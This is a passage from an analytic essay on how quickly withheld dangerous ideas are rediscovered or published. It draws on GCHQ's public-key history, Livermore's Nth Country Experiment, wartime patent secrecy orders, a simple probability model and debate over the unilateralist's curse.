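| Two layers of encryption, three messages | Williamson, 21 January 1974 | Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979 | About 5 years |
| A shared key from an exchange of powers | Williamson, written up 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months from the write-up |

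The last gap is the least reliable. Ellis writes that Williamson wrote down his method long after he thought of it, and the paper is dated two months after Diffie and Hellman's first conference talk. There is no sign that Williamson copied them, but the paper alone does not establish how long GCHQ had known the method. Diffie had more to lose than anyone from GCHQ's broader claim, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that he accepted it as a case of parallel invention.

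The wait for Ellis's idea was also shorter than six years if measured to its rediscovery rather than its publication. In the autumn of 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, devised his own way to agree on a secret key in public, but his paper did not appear until 1978.

The public discoveries depended on each other, so the other gaps are not independent measurements. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman looked for a method after Diffie and Hellman announced that one might exist, and they found it in ten months. The same step had taken GCHQ almost four years. The open community had more people who could try the problem, but luck also played a part. Cocks had only recently joined GCHQ when he heard about the problem, and by his own account he solved it that day.

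GCHQ gained little from its head start. Crypto-Gram (1998) notes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a telephone, did not appear until the mid-1980s, long after academics had developed the subject. GCHQ also missed two later public-key schemes that academics found. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, thinks that the agency had the mathematics but did not see its significance. GCHQ's secrecy kept the idea from foreign governments for about six years, but Britain did not use it in that time either. GCHQ then stayed silent for another 21 years, until December 1997, although the only secret left was that it had been first.

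### The Nth Country Experiment

Unlike Diffie and Hellman, physicists who tried to design an atomic bomb after 1945 knew that their problem had a solution. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began to test how far a small team could get with that knowledge and public sources.

In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible nuclear weapon design without using classified information (National Security Archive, 2025). The name referred to whichever country would be next to get the bomb. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a clue by looking surprised. The work took about three person-years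 and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that there is evidence the design would have worked, although people often cite the experiment as proof that secrecy about bomb design is useless. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, and a surviving fragment describes confidence in the expected yield as unwarranted. The best evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague, James Frank, had told him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

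The documents released since then give the other side some support. Frank described the experiment as a success in his introduction to an official briefing, and a State Department notice called the design workable. But Frank worked at the laboratory that ran the project, the State Department was advertising a talk by the participants, and neither document includes the calculations.

Even if the design would have worked, the physicists did not rediscover the bomb independently. They acknowledged that they had the advantage of knowing a bomb could be built, as well as two decades of published research on explosives and nuclear physics. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because Livermore had chosen these three from the top quarter of American physics graduates. The experiment is best treated as evidence of how long a few able people need to work out the details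 of something already known to be possible. AI developers have similarly reproduced models that their rivals had announced but not released.

Producing the plutonium was also a bigger obstacle to building a bomb than designing one. According to an appendix to the report, the production facilities would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. Even if the design did not stay secret, most governments would still be unable to build the weapon.

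### Wartime secrecy orders on American patents

During the Second World War the United States ordered thousands of inventions kept secret, then lifted nearly all of the orders at once. The economist Daniel Gross used these events to measure the effects of the secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022).

From July 1940 the Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret and could withhold their patents. It issued more than 11,000 such orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who disobeyed could go to prison for up to two years. On 30 November 1945 the government cancelled almost all the orders, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. An invention from 1941 therefore usually stayed secret for about four years, and one from early 1945 for a few months.

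Gross compared secret patents with others filed in the same year and technical field, and measured how often later patents cited them. Among firms that did no research for the government's wartime science office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed within three or four years, and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the originals. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

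Gross found no loss of citations for the government's own contractors. They could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted people, such as military suppliers, which may have allowed follow-on work to continue. They also had the government as a customer, which may be part of the explanation.

To test whether the inventions stayed secret, he identified word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly a hundred of them in secret patents, and tracked their use in other patents and in the books that Google has scanned. The words from secret patents became noticeably more common only in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

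Gross's results are good evidence that the government kept the information out of public view for up to five years, but much weaker evidence that nobody else had the ideas. If outsiders had quickly reinvented the inventions and written about them, some of the words for them should have spread earlier. But an independent inventor might have chosen a different name, and one who applied for a patent might have received a secrecy order too.

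### A model of the wait

As a simple model, suppose four other teams could find a withheld idea, each at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. Their combined rate is 0.4 a year, so the average wait until one of them finds it is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 years. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is e^(−0.4t).

Now suppose three of the four would also keep the idea secret. Only the fourth would publish it, so the average wait for publication is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 years.

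| Years since the first discovery | Chance that no other team has found it | Chance that it is still unpublished if three would stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 78% |
| 5 | 14% | 61% |
| 10 | 2% | 37% |

One scientist might expect others to find the idea within a few years and another might expect it to stay out of the journals for a decade. Both could be right, because whoever finds it may not publish it. The time until rediscovery matters more if a team might be building a weapon in secret, but if the danger comes from people who can only copy what they read, the time until publication matters more.

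Under this model, known cases can also make the wait for rediscovery look much shorter than it is. Suppose scientists withhold 100 ideas, each of which takes an average of ten years to be found again. After five years, about 39 will have been found, after an average delay of only 2.3 years. A historian who knew of only those 39 would conclude that secrets last about two years.

A single case provides very little evidence about the average wait. A wait of 6.4 years, like the one for Ellis's idea, would not be surprising whether the true average was 2 years or 100.

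The rate at which withheld ideas are found again changes over time. Nobody could have counted the neutrons from fission before Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, but several laboratories could afterwards. As instruments and computers improve, an estimate of the wait based on past cases will tend to be too long.

A hint that the idea works can raise every team's rate. If it made each rate five times as high, the average wait for the first of the four teams to succeed would fall from 2.5 years to 6 months. The Bell report gave Ellis such a hint, which removed his reason for not looking. Someone who announces a result but hides the method should plan for the shorter wait. Complete silence reveals less, although Flyorov drew a correct conclusion from it in 1942.

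The teams may also not be independent. The two bird flu groups, for example, shared a funder. Suppose there is an even chance that the field will turn towards the idea, giving each team a rate of 0.2, or that it will not, giving each a rate of zero. The average rate is still 0.1, but the chance that no other team has found the idea after five years rises from 14 to 51 per cent. Counting the laboratories able to do the work therefore tends to make withholding an idea look less effective than it is.

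### The unilateralist's curse

When several people already have a dangerous idea, any one of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that this will happen too often even if they all mean well. Suppose publication would be harmful, and each of ten people independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes.

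In one model, each person's estimate of the value of publishing equals its true value plus a random error, and the idea gets out if even the most optimistic person alone decides to publish. If the harm from publishing is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one publishes is about half.

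The hydrogen bomb is one example. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared an article on how the weapon worked, because its staff believed that nuclear secrecy prevented proper public debate. The US government obtained a court order to stop publication, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much of the same information. Two or three people were enough to disclose a secret that officials had kept for a quarter of a century.

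Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that a person in this position first compare reasons with the others who could act. The person may not know who the others are, or may be unable to explain the question without revealing the idea. A person who cannot consult anyone can instead estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful, since only then does the decision make a difference. This calls for a higher standard. In one version of the model, where a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, a lone decision-maker should publish whenever the estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

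They also suggest that researchers go along with the group's decision even if they still disagree with it. Researchers could follow a journal's screening procedure, accept a majority vote, or act on how they expect such a vote would go. Requiring everyone's consent before publication would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would decide and the group would suppress too much.

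Critics reply that the historical record supports people who acted alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that much recognised progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. Their paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought nobody should leak them, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

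The paper offers several answers. People may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than their failures, and a vote could include outsiders who would have wanted the papers published. Scholars of earlier centuries may have deferred so much to authority that some rashness was a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for being first, which encourages them to publish.

Silence is better evidence that an idea should be withheld when the people keeping quiet would have gained by speaking. The officials around Ellsberg had security clearances and careers that depended on discretion, so their silence was poor evidence that secrecy served the public. Scientists usually gain by publishing, so if several of them have had the same result for a year and none has published it, a newcomer should take their silence seriously, after checking that they have noticed what the result could do.

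The calculation also holds only if people make their mistakes independently. Ten colleagues who rely on the same flawed risk assessment will tend to be wrong together, so the chance that at least one publishes could be much closer to 10 per cent than to 65. However, a majority vote will not correct an error that most of them share.

The curse and the rediscovery argument lead to opposite conclusions about what someone should do when many others have the same idea. According to the rediscovery argument, one person's silence achieves little because one of the others will publish soon. Bostrom and his colleagues would tell each person to be more cautious because so many have the idea, but this works only to the extent that the others follow the same advice. In the model of four teams, persuading three to stay silent lengthens the average wait from 2.5 years to 10, and a discoverer who cannot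 reach the fourth team cannot expect a longer wait.
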